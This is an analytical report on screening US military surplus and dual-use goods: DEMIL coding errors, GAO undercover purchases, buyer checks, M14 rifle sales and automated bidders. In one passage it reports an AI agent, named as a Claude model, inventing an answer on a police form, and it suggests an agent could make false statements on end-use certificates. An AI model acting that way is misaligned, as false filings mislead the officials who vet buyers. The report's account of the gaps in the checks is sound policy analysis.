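Manufacturers' checks are probably the biggest difference between buying advanced equipment new and buying it at auction. A company that sells a complex machine tool usually discusses the buyer's work, visits or asks about the site, checks credit and trains the operators. Most of this is ordinary business, but it gives the seller several chances to notice that a customer's story makes no sense. An auctioneer selling the same machine ten years later may know only that the bidder has registered and can pay.

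For ordinary goods, the difference is smaller than it looks, because anyone can order a new drill press or welder online without explaining what it is for. Export controls also apply when the first owner resells a machine. Some makers of advanced machine tools fit a device that disables the machine if somebody moves it, until the maker unlocks it. That check still applies after later sales, as long as the device works and the maker still supports it.

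Auctions leave records that can be good enough to identify buyers. For vehicle sales, GSA (2025) makes out the title form only to the registered bidder. It limits credit card payments to $24,999.99 per card per day and bars buyers from splitting a payment to stay under the limit. Debit cards have no such limit but must be backed by a US financial institution. These rules don't check what the buyer intends, but they connect each vehicle to a name and usually to a bank. GAO identified at least 79 buyers behind 216 sales of sensitive military items, though its own investigator was buying under a false name.

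Records are weaker for other equipment. A lathe has no title document, and its second or third owner can sell it privately with only a receipt, but the maker of a new machine often has its serial number, delivery address and service history. Batch lots have the weakest records because, under the Department of Defense rule, a single cover document accounts for the whole lot and the individual items "lose their identity".

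## Sorting and destroying dangerous goods before sale

The thin records of batch lots would matter less if the lots never contained anything dangerous. The US military tries to keep dangerous goods out by sorting its goods before sale. It destroys the most dangerous ones, checks who is buying some of the others, and lets any eligible bidder buy the rest. These precautions work only if the goods are sorted correctly.

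### What the codes mean

The military sorts surplus property by DEMIL code. DEMIL stands for demilitarization, which means destroying or altering military property so that it can no longer serve its military purpose. The Defense Logistics Agency's current table, *Demilitarization (DEMIL) Codes*, has nine letters and draws on two export control lists. The US Munitions List covers weapons and other military goods, and the Commerce Control List covers dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones.

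| Code | Goods | Treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low-risk goods | Sale without an end-use certificate, though exports may need a license |
| Q with integrity code 6 | Less sensitive goods on the Commerce Control List | Sale after a check on the buyer |
| Q with integrity code 3 | Sensitive goods on the Commerce Control List | Mutilation to scrap |
| B | Munitions List goods that still have this older code | Mutilation to scrap |
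| C | Military goods with identifiable key parts | Removal or destruction of the key parts |
| D | Military goods that are sensitive as a whole | Total destruction |
| E and F | Goods that need a specific method or are hazardous to destroy | Destruction under special instructions |
| P | Classified goods | Destruction of the classified features, then of anything else sensitive |
| G | Ammunition and explosives | Destruction by specialists |

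Buyers generally need an end-use certificate for goods with any code except A, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Demilitarization (DEMIL) & Trade Security*. In practice this mainly affects code Q goods with a 6, because the military destroys or mutilates most goods with other codes before selling what is left.

In the supply catalog, a second character next to the letter, called the integrity code, mostly records whether the military's coding office has checked the letter. A blank means the office has not reviewed it, a 1 means the office has accepted it, and a 2 means the item's managers have since overridden the office. The digits 3 and 6 instead record how sensitive an item is. Inside the United States, the military must scrap code Q goods marked 3 but can sell those marked 6, so a single wrong digit can put a sensitive item on sale. The table has no rule for code Q goods in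 the United States whose integrity code is blank or any other digit. Outside the United States, the military scraps all code Q goods.

The military's rules for code B goods have become much stricter. In 2006 it still sold these goods, including the 15 frequency counters in GAO's price comparison, to buyers with an approved certificate. Its 2011 manual required staff to mutilate them once the military had no further use for them, and this is still the rule.

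An ordinary drill press or pickup truck would normally get code A, and a machine tool advanced enough to have its own entry on the Commerce Control List would normally get code Q. So the codes can keep weapons technology off the market, but they do little to limit how much ordinary equipment one buyer collects.

### From the catalog to the shredder

A Navy circuit card is a useful item to follow. It was part of a system that supplies the Navy with intelligence and surveillance, and it entered the catalog with code A. Reviewers changed this to D, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The Services Need To Improve Accuracy When Initially Assigning Demilitarization Codes* (2014). Under the current manual, the Department of Defense's *Defense Demilitarization* (2022), and the procedures that GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2022) describes, such a card would go through five steps:

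1. The service that manages the card chooses a code when it buys the card. A coder looks for the card in a set of technical tables and then works through a fixed series of questions. Is it ammunition? Is it classified? Would destroying it be hazardous or need a special method? If none of these applies, the coder chooses between D, for total destruction, and C, for destroying key parts.
2. The service registers the card under a stock number, the 13-digit number that identifies a type of item in US military supply. The coding office accepts or challenges the code. If the item's managers don't answer a challenge within 90 days, the office changes the code anyway.
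3. Every identical card has the same code for as long as the military uses it. If someone alters a card enough to change its technical characteristics, the altered card needs a new stock number and a fresh review.
4. When the service no longer needs the card, it sends it to DLA Disposition Services. The branch's Controlled Property Verification Office checks the code again before the card can go on sale.
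5. Staff destroy the card. The manual prefers shredding for large quantities. The person who did or witnessed the work signs a certificate, and a government employee, usually from the next level up, signs to verify it. Knowingly signing a false certificate is a felony.

If the card had been assigned code A, it might not have received a final check or been shredded. Coding officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that the services did not have to send code A goods to the disposal branch, so nobody would necessarily have looked at the code again.

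Under the manual's rules, a lack of technical knowledge at the destruction stage tends to lead staff to destroy more, but an oversight during coding tends to release goods. If staff can't identify the key parts of a code C item, such as a gun barrel or the fittings that hold a wing, they must treat the whole item as code D. If nobody with the right technical knowledge is available to judge how far to destroy a code D item, staff must reduce it to scrap. But a coder who fails to find an item in the technical tables then checks the Commerce Control List, and gives the item code A if it has no entry there either.

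Destruction takes a large share of some equipment off the market. From fiscal 2019 to 2021, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps sent 7,032 Humvees, a type of military utility vehicle, to the disposal branch. The branch destroyed 5,745 of them, or 82%, and its contractor sold just 65 to the public, according to GAO's audit. The Army had already stripped many of its vehicles of engines, transmissions and tires. The Marine Corps traded in or sold another 1,141 Humvees to a private contractor, which handled any demilitarization, and received $114.1 million in exchange value, or about $100,000 per vehicle. Destroying more than necessary can therefore be expensive.

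### Wrong codes

The best measure of coding errors is old, covering the two years to September 2012. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the coding office judged 8,872 of the 33,364 codes assigned by the services and other defense bodies in that period, or 27%, to be wrong. The Air Force's rate was 33%. Air Force staff on the Predator drone program had given code A to 453 new items. The office challenged 310 of these, and all 310 ended up with a code that required demilitarization.

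The 27% is not an estimate of how many dangerous goods reached the public, because the coding office caught these errors in first-draft codes, and some of them overstated the danger. Staff had marked a printer for total destruction, for example, when it needed none. Other errors understated the danger. Staff had given an aircraft ejection seat code D instead of G, the code for explosives, and that mistake could have led to an injury when someone tried to destroy the seat.

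The bigger worry was the backlog of unchecked older stock numbers. Correcting new codes took up the office's staff time, and about 12.1 million older numbers were still waiting for review in August 2012. Some 5.1 million of those had code A. If just 1% of these codes were wrong, the military would have been free to sell 51,000 types of item that it should have controlled. The backlog was still about 12 million in June 2014.

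Poor training was one cause. At the three supply centers that the auditors visited, 178 of the 398 people required to take the three-day coding course had not completed it. The multiple later reviews, meant to make the system safer, also made coders less careful because they expected somebody else to catch their mistakes. In a 2006 study, a contractor had already called demilitarization "more of an afterthought" for the people assigning codes.

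More recent evidence covers whether databases agree on the codes, not whether the codes are right. In 2022 GAO compared the services' records with the central catalog for 437 stock numbers, all for large items such as trucks and trailers. The codes matched for 413. Of the other 24, 11 had a documented change of code. The remaining 13, covering 498 vehicles and other large items, had no documented change. The Army's database gave some container-handling vehicles code A, while the central catalog gave them code C, which requires significant destruction. The auditors could not find out what the Army had done with these vehicles.

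The comparison found few mismatches, but it would have counted a wrong code as a match if both databases had the same one. The Department of Defense initially rejected GAO's recommendation to reconcile its codes because it said it already had a process for accuracy. It later set up two channels for challenging codes, and in June 2026 it upgraded the central catalog to speed up reviews. GAO has since closed that recommendation as implemented. Its other recommendation, for guidance on weighing security against needless destruction, was still open in June 2026.

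The department's inspector general also examined disposal again in 2022 and recommended that the services review a Defense Logistics Agency report on inaccurate condition codes, which record whether goods still work, not whether they are dangerous. No public audit since 2020 appears to have repeated the 2014 count of wrong DEMIL codes, so the current error rate is unknown.

### Missing stock numbers and mixed lots

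A correct DEMIL code in the catalog is useful only if staff can match it to the item. They do this by stock number, but some goods don't have one. Staff may instead use a local stock number ending in a short description such as "monitor" or "boots", which is enough to find a shelf but not to look up a DEMIL code. Research equipment is a particular problem. According to the Department of Defense manual, it is often unique, has no stock number and comes with less documentation than a production model.

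Labels can also be wrong. In its 2006 investigation, GAO found that the contractor had sold the timing unit for $65 as code B, although the catalog listed it as code D. Another label gave code Q for a set of optical prisms whose stock number corresponded to code D. Investigators inspected the boxes and found lenses instead, which were also code D and for which a bidder paid $909. Comparing each listing with the catalog would have caught the wrong codes, but finding the lenses required opening the boxes.

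Batch lots made this worse. One lot of 609 items was mostly tents, canteens, first aid pouches and other field gear, but it also held three code D ceramic body armor inserts of a type troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were still using. The 591-item electronics lot that sold for about $58 contained 82 code D microcircuits, but the advertisement mentioned only 12 of them. GAO's undercover investigator bought both lots.

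Staff combined items into these lots without adequately inspecting each one first, probably because a $129 lot brings in too little to pay for much inspection. Nobody had to deceive the seller about the contents.

### Seven months of monitoring

The military promised to fix these problems at a congressional hearing in July 2006. GAO's *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007) tested whether it had. From September 2006 to March 2007, investigators monitored the sales website of Government Liquidation, the military's contractor at the time. They compared each item's stock number with the codes in the central catalog and with separate lists of controlled goods. When a number matched, they checked whether anyone withdrew the item before it sold.

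| Month | Items on offer | Items that GAO could test | Share tested | Sales of items that required demilitarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 697,889 | 587,796 | 84% | 295 |
| October 2006 | 551,894 | 470,277 | 85% | 0 |
| November 2006 | 3,172,916 | 2,888,118 | 91% | 0 |
| December 2006 | 1,662,949 | 1,416,766 | 85% | 0 |
| January 2007 | 1,411,296 | 1,294,750 | 92% | 0 |
| February 2007 | 1,183,428 | 1,088,941 | 92% | 0 |
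| March 2007 | 2,704,962 | 2,504,011 | 93% | 0 |
| **Total** | **11,385,334** | **10,250,659** | **90%** | **295** |

Of the 295 items the contractor sold in September, 216 were code D and 79 were code C. Some were parts for the F-14 fighter. GAO passed the details to criminal investigators. In later months, GAO kept finding items coded for demilitarization on the website, but the military or its contractor withdrew them before they sold.

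The military told GAO that it had made these changes:

- It consolidated batch lots at four sites and physically inspected all the property in them.
- It compared all property with a list of goods that it must not sell, and checked the whole catalog every day for changed codes.
- It ran automated reviews of the sales website and assigned staff to look through it as well.
- It tightened the release of goods to walk-in customers.
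- It added more types of goods to its list of controlled property.
- It began reviewing completed sales so that it could recover goods sold by mistake.
- It changed the contractor's incentives.

The new contract terms, which date from September 2006, rewarded the contractor for finding controlled goods on the website and removing them before sale, and penalized it for selling them. Without such terms, a company that makes its money from sales would lose a little each time it withdrew an item. But most of the changes came within a few months of one another, so GAO's figures can't show how much the incentives contributed. A penalty also works only if somebody notices the sale, and when an item has the wrong code, the sale looks proper and the contractor pays nothing.

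The scale of the cleanup suggests how much had been going wrong earlier. Between August 2006 and March 2007, the military reported removing 59,762 inventory entries of sensitive property, covering 1.3 million pieces, from its disposal system. By the end of May 2007, the total had reached 2.4 million pieces, though not all of them would have gone to public sale.

### What zero sales can show

From October to March, GAO tested 9,662,863 items and found no sales of items the catalog marked for demilitarization. In September, the rate had been 295 in 587,796, or about one in 2,000. At that rate, the following six months would have produced about 4,850 such sales. Chance can't explain the difference, so the screening had clearly improved.

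A common rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. Here that limit is 3 in 9.66 million, or about one in 3.2 million. But the limit is too low for these sales, because mistakes with stock numbers are not independent. One wrong entry can release hundreds of identical items at once, after months without a problem.

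The zeros also cover only one kind of mistake, the sale of an item whose stock number correctly identified it as dangerous. GAO accepted the military's codes as they stood, so its test relied on the same catalog as the screening it was testing. If one in every 10,000 of the tested items had code A but should have had code D, about 966 dangerous items would have been on offer over the six months, and the table would still show zero. The table would also not show a dangerous item that was in the wrong box or under another item's stock number, because investigators compared numbers on a website and did not open the lots.

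GAO could not test 1,024,582 items offered between October and March because they had no valid stock number. If the contractor had sold controlled goods among them at September's rate, about 510 would have reached the public. The true figure was probably lower. Partial stock numbers suggested that many of the items were office equipment, computers, furniture, parts and machinery, and the military said it inspected such goods by hand and withheld any that it could not code. However, items without valid stock numbers usually went into batch lots, where earlier inspections had failed.

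In February 2007, the contractor sold about 1,400 F-14 parts that the military had decided not to sell. The table still shows zero for that month because the parts were on a separate list of controlled goods and did not require demilitarization.

### The F-14 parts

Iran bought 79 F-14s from American manufacturers before its 1979 revolution, and by 2007 a lack of parts had grounded most of them, according to Senator Wyden's office (2007). The US Navy retired its own F-14s in September 2006. This left the American military with spare parts for an aircraft that only Iran was still trying to fly. US customs agents had already found parts from the military's auctions being shipped to Iran.

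In January 2007, an Associated Press investigation found that buyers for countries including Iran and China had exploited security gaps in surplus sales, according to AviationPros' *Pentagon Suspends Sale of F-14 Parts* (2007). Late that month, the military stopped selling F-14 parts while it carried out a review that it promised would be "comprehensive" (The New York Sun, *Military Will Stop Sales of Surplus F-14 Aircraft Parts*).

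The sale of the 1,400 parts came after that announcement. The Defense Logistics Agency had newly classed them as sensitive because they could fit an F-14, and had added them to its control list. But nobody had properly updated the automated system that compared the website with the list, so for several weeks it kept applying the old classification. The military told GAO that it fixed this in March and was trying to get the parts back.

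Members of Congress wanted a ban that did not depend on the military's own rules. According to the summary in ProPublica's *H.R.1441*, a House bill from March 2007 would have stopped the Department of Defense from selling any F-14 part, except to museums and similar bodies preserving the aircraft. The Senate added a ban to its annual defense bill that October, and the ban became law in January 2008.

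Banning the sale of every part for one aircraft is simpler than assigning a code to each part, because nobody has to judge whether a bracket or cable is sensitive. But someone still has to know which parts fit the aircraft, so a ban alone would not have prevented the February mistake. Destroying the aircraft and their parts is more reliable, and the US military eventually destroyed nearly all of its F-14s.

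Making an exception required new legislation. On April 28, 2026, the Senate passed a bill to let the Navy give three retired F-14s to a museum in Alabama, with spare parts to make one of them fit to fly or display, according to TWZ's *The F-14 Tomcat May Actually Fly Again Over The United States*. The original reason for the controls may have disappeared by then, since Jennings (2026), in *US 'Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, reads the bill as a sign that none of Iran's F-14s had survived.

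### Applying the scaling test

Destroying goods and screening them by code are parts of the same system, but they do very differently on the four questions.

| Question | Destruction before sale | Screening by code |
|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer's cost rise with the number of attempts? | No, but extra attempts gain nothing | No, and a buyer that sees more listings will come across more mistakes |
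| Does it rely on the buyer's statements? | No | No, except for code Q goods with a 6 |
| Can one mistaken approval be reused? | Rarely, because staff destroy and certify actual goods | Yes, for every item with that stock number |
| Can a mistaken sale be undone? | The question doesn't arise if the work is complete | Only if the seller can find the goods and get them back |

Destruction works against automated bidders because it leaves nothing for them to buy. Once a circuit card has been shredded, it doesn't matter how many of them bid or what they put on a form. The main weakness is that a certificate of destruction may be false or careless, and the second signature is meant to make that less likely.

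Screening is less effective when buyers can exploit the same coding mistake repeatedly. When a person browses surplus listings, a wrongly coded item may sell to someone who never realizes what it is. Software that reads every listing is more likely to identify the item, and it can search for others with the same number. An automated buyer might also acquire such an item without anyone intending harm, because it was cheap and matched a description. The military's error rate therefore matters more as buyers search more thoroughly.

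Sellers can also automate some of this work. In 2007 the military was already checking its whole catalog for changed codes every day. An AI model could now compare the descriptions of unreviewed code A items with the technical tables and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Code A items should come first because a wrong A can lead to the sale of a dangerous item, while most other errors waste money or delay disposal. The model should not be able to approve codes by itself, because if it misclassified one family of parts, it could give the same wrong code to thousands of stock numbers in an afternoon.

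## Checking the buyer before sale

Some military goods are too sensitive to sell to just anyone but not dangerous enough to destroy. In the United States, these are now mainly code Q goods marked 6. They are sold in working order, so it is very important that the seller judges the buyer correctly.

### The certificate and the clearance

A buyer of such goods has to state their identity and intended use on an end-use certificate, DLA Form 1822. The Defense Logistics Agency uses the answers to decide whether the buyer is eligible, and later to hold the buyer to the terms of the sale. An internal instruction, the Defense Logistics Agency's *Trade Security Controls (TSC) for Transfers of Export-Controlled Department of Defense (DoD)* (2024), sets out the steps:

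1. The seller collects the certificate and sends it to the agency's trade security program office.
2. The program office logs the certificate and checks that the paperwork is complete.
3. An assessment office under the agency's inspector general looks into the buyer and recommends approval or refusal.
4. The program office decides and tells the seller.
5. A refused buyer can appeal in writing to a board, whose members vote. A senior official has the final word.

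Staff may not release the goods, physically or on paper, until the buyer has a favorable assessment. The agency can refuse buyers who have been convicted of breaking export law or of an offense that suggests dishonesty in business, such as forgery or tax evasion. It can also refuse buyers who won't supply evidence the assessors ask for, and buyers under 21, although 18-year-olds can buy ordinary surplus. Anyone on the government's lists of debarred or sanctioned parties is ineligible.

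A buyer's first check can take up to 60 days, according to the Defense Logistics Agency, and the sales officer can't award the goods until the check is complete. The clearance is generally good for five years. Later awards are quicker, but the buyer still has to submit a new certificate for every sale that requires one.

Assessors can compare a buyer's identity and criminal record with official data. The intended use is much harder to verify because it hasn't happened yet. Assessors can judge whether the plan makes sense for that kind of business, but they have no official data to check it against.

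None of the steps shows whether a person chose the goods. A company could get its clearance honestly and then let an agent pick lots and fill in certificates for the next five years. If the agent invented an answer, as the Claude model did on the Philadelphia police form, it would make a false statement in the name of a buyer with a clean record.

The check also doesn't cover every resale. For sales in the United States, the instruction requires an assessment only of the first buyer to take title from the military, unless the military will share in the resale proceeds. GovPlanet's owner does not pay the military a share of its resale earnings, so this rule alone would not cover GovPlanet's customers. The sales contract can extend the check to them, and under the instruction, sales vendors are to pass on completed certificates. But the instruction does not require a check on whoever buys from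 those customers.

### GAO's undercover purchases in 2006

In June 2005, a military official told a House subcommittee that GAO had obtained restricted goods only because it was GAO, and that a private buyer would have failed. The subcommittee asked GAO to test that claim and discussed the results at a hearing of the House Committee on Government Reform (2006).

A GAO investigator posed as a private citizen under a fictitious identity and opened an account with the military's sales contractor. In March and April 2006, the investigator made five purchases that involved sensitive goods.

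| Purchase | Price paid | Original cost | End-use certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing unit | $65 | $343,695 | Approved in April 2006 |
| Batch lot with 82 microcircuits and two guided-weapon test sets | About $58 | $112,700 | Approved in May 2006 |
| Frequency counter | $475 | $1,685 | Approved in May 2006 |
| Lot advertised as including a signal coupler for the F-14 | $186 | $1,876 | None reported |
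| Batch lot with three body armor inserts | $129 | $1,471 | None reported |
| **Total** | **$914** | **$461,427** | |

The investigator paid 0.2% of the original cost, but this is little evidence of typical discounts because the timing unit alone accounts for 74% of the original cost and the batch lots contained hundreds of ordinary items. GAO never received the coupler, as the item it was sent did not match the stock number in the advertisement.

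An official from the agency's criminal investigation branch told the investigator that the details on the buyer's application did not match official data and that the buyer had no credit history. The investigator gave an explanation and sent a supporting document, which was also false, and the official approved the certificate. GAO reported that the agency then approved the later certificates based on the information it already had on file.

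The check detected the false identity, but the buyer was still approved. Paul Peters, who ran the military's disposal service, told the hearing that "alarms went off" but that the assessor had not resolved the discrepancies before approving the buyer. He said assessors were getting extra training to prevent a repeat. John Ryan, a GAO special agent, thought the problem was wider. He said staff accepted whatever applicants told them in order to fill in a blank, and he wanted them to pass warning signs to agents with experience of interviewing people. If Ryan was right, training was only part of the answer, because assessors would still have less work if they approved a doubtful buyer than if they pursued their doubts.

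The hearing also exposed some confusion about penalties. Peters knew of no position his agency would take on prosecuting a false applicant. Ryan pointed out that lying to the government on such a form is a federal crime. But a criminal penalty deters few people if assessors don't refer cases to investigators, because a dishonest buyer whose application fails then loses very little.

GAO tested only one false identity, twenty years ago, so we can't estimate an error rate from its result. The written procedure has improved since then. One office now assesses the buyer and another decides, and the program office logs every certificate. However, the instruction's examples of reasons for refusal do not include an identity that fails to match official data. GAO's 2007 follow-up monitored the goods on the sales website, so it does not show whether the assessors' training worked.

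GAO reported no certificate for two of the five purchases. Checking the buyer doesn't help when the seller has mistaken a sensitive item for an ordinary one. The military no longer relies on its judgment of the buyer for items with code B or D, which staff must now destroy or mutilate. Every sensitive item in the table had one of these codes.

The sales contractor separately checked buyers of federally regulated medical and laboratory equipment. Buyers had to certify that they were licensed practitioners or that they lawfully made or refurbished such devices. This check had the same weakness as the military assessors' checks, because the contractor approved a false certificate from the investigator, who bought a field X-ray enclosure for $87.

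GAO also identified at least 79 other buyers in 216 sales of 2,669 sensitive items between November 2005 and June 2006, an average of about 34 items per buyer, and referred the sales to law enforcement. It did not establish what kinds of people the buyers were, and some may have been surplus dealers who did not know what was in the lots they bought. The sales figures also exclude the goods that GAO's investigators collected from two military warehouses in June 2006 without buying anything.

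### Private sellers in 2009

Most sellers of used or new equipment are private companies, and nobody in government assesses their customers. In *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, Kutz (2009) told Congress about a GAO test of such companies that ran from May 2008 to June 2009. Using a fictitious company and false names, investigators approached US manufacturers and distributors about 12 kinds of military or dual-use product. They bought ten for about $14,300 in total, and a distributor lent them two encrypted radios for free. They also confirmed they could have bought an oscilloscope, but decided it was too expensive.

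The goods included a high-voltage switch that has medical uses but can also serve in a nuclear weapon, and a used $570 engine computer for the F-16 fighter. The seller had obtained the computer from the Department of Defense, which shows how the military's first customer can resell an item to someone else.

Several sellers had checks of their own, although the law did not require any.

| Seller's check | Why it failed |
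|---|---|
| A form stating the buyer's name and intended use | Sellers kept the form as a record and did not verify it |
| Military identification, for infrared flags | The seller did not ask for it |
| Military identification, for a protective vest | The seller accepted a false one, noticed that two addresses differed, and checked only that the credit card was valid |
| Sales to military and police only, for a night-vision device | The seller approved the company as a reseller, and the limit did not apply to resellers |
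| A copy of a driver's license, for the radios | The seller made no other check |
| A search of public records, for the engine computer | The search raised no suspicion |

These companies knew about export law. The maker of a motion sensor for aircraft and missiles trained its staff on export rules, hired consultants and warned the investigators that the part was subject to export restrictions, but it had no procedure for validating a customer inside the United States.

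One mistaken approval could also have led to much larger orders. Several sellers quoted prices for more units, in one case up to 100. As an approved reseller, the fictitious company could have obtained many night-vision devices.

Contracts between companies provided some discipline. The flags' manufacturer required its distributor to ask for military identification. After learning of the lapse from GAO, the manufacturer said it would no longer let that distributor sell the flags.

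The test covered sales by manufacturers and distributors, and every item except the engine computer was new. GAO avoided auction sites and private individuals, though in 2008 its investigators had bought F-14 parts, night-vision goggles and body armor on eBay and Craigslist. GAO also did not try to buy a large machine tool, whose maker would normally get to know the customer. Buying small components new seems to have involved little more scrutiny than buying them at auction.

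US law at the time regulated exports but largely did not regulate domestic sales. Sellers had no duty to investigate a domestic buyer, but could be liable if they knew or had reason to know that the buyer represented a foreign government or planned to export the item. Representative Bart Stupak called this "an enormous loophole in the law", according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*. Border checks could not make up for this loophole. GAO's investigators mailed non-working copies of some items out of the country undetected, and officials said it was impossible to search every package.

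Kutz's account is an unreliable guide to a private seller's duties in 2026. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has replaced most of the 1979 law that Kutz cites. The Export Administration Regulations prohibit a seller from going ahead with a sale while knowing that an export violation is about to happen. Knowing includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and regulators can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoids the facts. The rule penalizes sellers who ignore warning signs but does not require them to verify every domestic customer. Some goods have stricter rules. Licensed gun dealers, for example, must run background checks.

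### What repeated attempts do to a check

If reviewers wrongly approve a false application with probability q, and n such applications are independent of one another, the probability that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

These numbers are illustrative, because GAO's tests don't provide an error rate for trade security checks. If the error rate q is 2%, the chance of at least one approval passes 50% at the 35th application and reaches 87% at the 100th. To keep that chance to 5% over 100 applications, reviewers would have to cut their error rate to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

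The wait for a first clearance doesn't prevent someone from applying many times under different names. One applicant who waited 60 days for each answer would need more than 16 years to make 100 applications, but 100 applications under different names could all be pending during the same 60 days, unless the office had too few staff to process them. Software could easily keep the hundred sets of answers consistent, which would be hard for a person.

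The formula assumes that reviewers treat each application as though they had never seen the others. Pooled records break this assumption. Suppose that after each refusal there is a probability d that the office links the remaining applications to the refused one, perhaps through a shared address or bank account, and rejects them all. The chance that any application passes is then:

q × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r), where r = (1 − q)(1 − d)

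Here r is the probability that an application fails without exposing the others. With q at 2% and n at 100, the results are:

| Chance of a link after each refusal (d) | Chance that at least one application passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

Even a poor system for linking applications helps a lot. A 10% chance of a link reduces the risk from 87% to 17%, whereas halving the reviewers' error rate without any links reduces it only to 63%. Private sellers are at a disadvantage because, if each company keeps its own records, a customer refused by one can go to another that has no record of the refusal, and d is close to zero.

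Pooled records can also make things worse, as they did in 2006. If reviewers assessed every certificate independently with a 2% error rate, a false buyer would get three approvals in a row eight times in a million. If the second and third approvals follow from the first, the probability is 2%, or 2,500 times as high. The file in GAO's case was harmful because it passed on the approval without the doubts. If reviewers had marked the mismatch with official data as unresolved, the next assessor would have had a reason to stop.

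In the model, false applications have something in common for reviewers to find, which makes the reviewers' job easier. Such links would be rarer if companies hid their owners. The model also leaves out mistaken links, such as those between two honest firms that share a warehouse address, so an office that relied heavily on matching would need a quick appeals process.

### A stricter check: surplus M14 rifles

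The military's M14 rifles are going to the public under much tighter rules. The Civilian Marksmanship Program, a federally chartered nonprofit that promotes firearms training, announced on July 24, 2026 that it had special authorization to sell them. Military Times' *CMP approved to sell more than 100,000 surplus M14 rifles* (August 2026) reported a price of around $2,000 each.

The Civilian Marksmanship Program expects to start online sales of surplus M14 rifles in mid-to-late January 2027 (*M14 Announcements*, 2026). By mid-November it had received over 25,000 rifles and hoped to have several thousand ready for the opening. *Civilians will soon be able to purchase surplus M14 rifles* (Terrill, 2026) puts the number ready for sale early in the year at about 27,000.

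Under the Civilian Marksmanship Program's *Purchase Eligibility Requirements*, a rifle buyer must provide or pass:

- proof of US citizenship and age
- proof of membership in an affiliated organization
- proof of marksmanship or similar activity, which the program waives for surplus rifles if the buyer is over 60
- a signed and notarized form
- an FBI background check
- any permit that the buyer's state requires.

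In several states the rifle must also go to a licensed dealer instead of the buyer's home. Some of these requirements come from the sections of the U.S. Code that follow *Reservation of firearms, ammunition, and parts*. Those sections limit individual sales to citizens who belong to an affiliated gun club, require a criminal records check and prohibit sales to anyone with a felony conviction.

The membership rule is a weak barrier, since many clubs charge $25 or less and accept members online. The notarized form and the background check are stricter because they tie the order to one identifiable adult. An agent could fill in the paperwork, but an eligible person would still have to sign it.

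A limit on quantity would matter even more to an automated buyer, but reports of the limit differ. Fedeli (2026) writes in *CMP to Sell Converted M14 Machine Guns to Civilians*, an article for a website run by the gun-control group Everytown, that the program plans to allow two rifles per buyer per year. Military Times reports two "at a time". Under an annual limit, it would take 50 eligible people to collect 100 rifles within a year. If the limit applied only to each order, one person could keep ordering.

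The program also says it will convert each M14, which was built to fire automatically, to permanent semi-automatic fire before sale and track the conversion by serial number. A buyer approved by mistake should therefore not receive a working machine gun. Fedeli questions the legal basis for this approach because the federal firearms bureau's position is that a machine gun legally remains one until its frame or receiver is destroyed. The program has not published an analysis of why its converted rifles are different.

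The listed requirements do not include a statement of what the rifle is for. The program therefore does not have to judge buyers' intentions, but a straw buyer, who is eligible, could secretly buy for someone else. GAO's *Civilian Marksmanship Program*, a 2019 review, found that the program had procedures to address the legal requirements for its sales. The review did not include undercover tests like those of 2006 and 2009, so it does not show how often ineligible buyers get through.

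### How the buyer checks scale

| Question | Trade security check | Private sellers' checks in 2009 | M14 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer's cost rise with the number of attempts? | Not much, and purchases get quicker after the first clearance | Hardly at all | Yes, if the limit is two rifles a year |
| Does it rely on the buyer's statements? | Partly: assessors can verify identity but not future use | Almost entirely | Less: it uses documents and government records |
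| Can one mistaken approval be reused? | Yes, generally for five years | Yes, for repeat and larger orders | Yes, but only up to the limit on quantity |
| Can a mistaken sale be undone? | Only if investigators recover the goods | Only if investigators recover the goods | Only if investigators recover the rifle, though its serial number helps |

The M14 rules would probably work best against automated buyers, but applying them to all used equipment would be excessive. Few people would accept a notarized form and an FBI check to buy a drill press, and a company couldn't meet the marksmanship requirement. The quantity limit would be easier to apply to other goods. The Defense Logistics Agency could clear a buyer for a stated type and value of goods and reassess the buyer when orders exceed it. A laboratory cleared for two oscilloscopes could then buy them without further delay, but an agent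 using the same clearance to order forty would trigger a new assessment.

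## Tracing an automated purchase to a responsible person

A quantity limit works only if the seller can tell which orders come from the same buyer. When software places the orders, someone has to trace each one back through an agent, an account and perhaps a company to a person. Contract law usually settles who has to pay, but finding that person and showing what they intended is harder.

### Who has to pay

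Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Its section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An agent can also form a contract with a person. A principal therefore can't avoid paying for a lathe just by showing that nobody reviewed its agent's bid.

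Under the act, someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's website can sometimes cancel the order, but a principal whose own agent makes the same mistake does not have this right. A seller who wants payment must still show that the agent was acting for that principal, and can use any relevant evidence, such as the login.

The UN's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is a template that countries can enact. According to the guide by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, article 7 first attributes an automated action to a person using any procedure the parties have agreed on. An auction site could write into its terms that every bid from an account counts as the account holder's. If there is no such agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its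 settings and who benefited. The action is still attributed to that person if they didn't know about each step or the result was unexpected.

Article 8, which is optional, stops a seller from relying on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that the principal did not expect it. If an agent bid $50,000 for a $5,000 drill press, the principal might escape the contract. If it bought a second snowboard at a fair price, the principal would probably have to pay. Under article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse breaking a legal rule.

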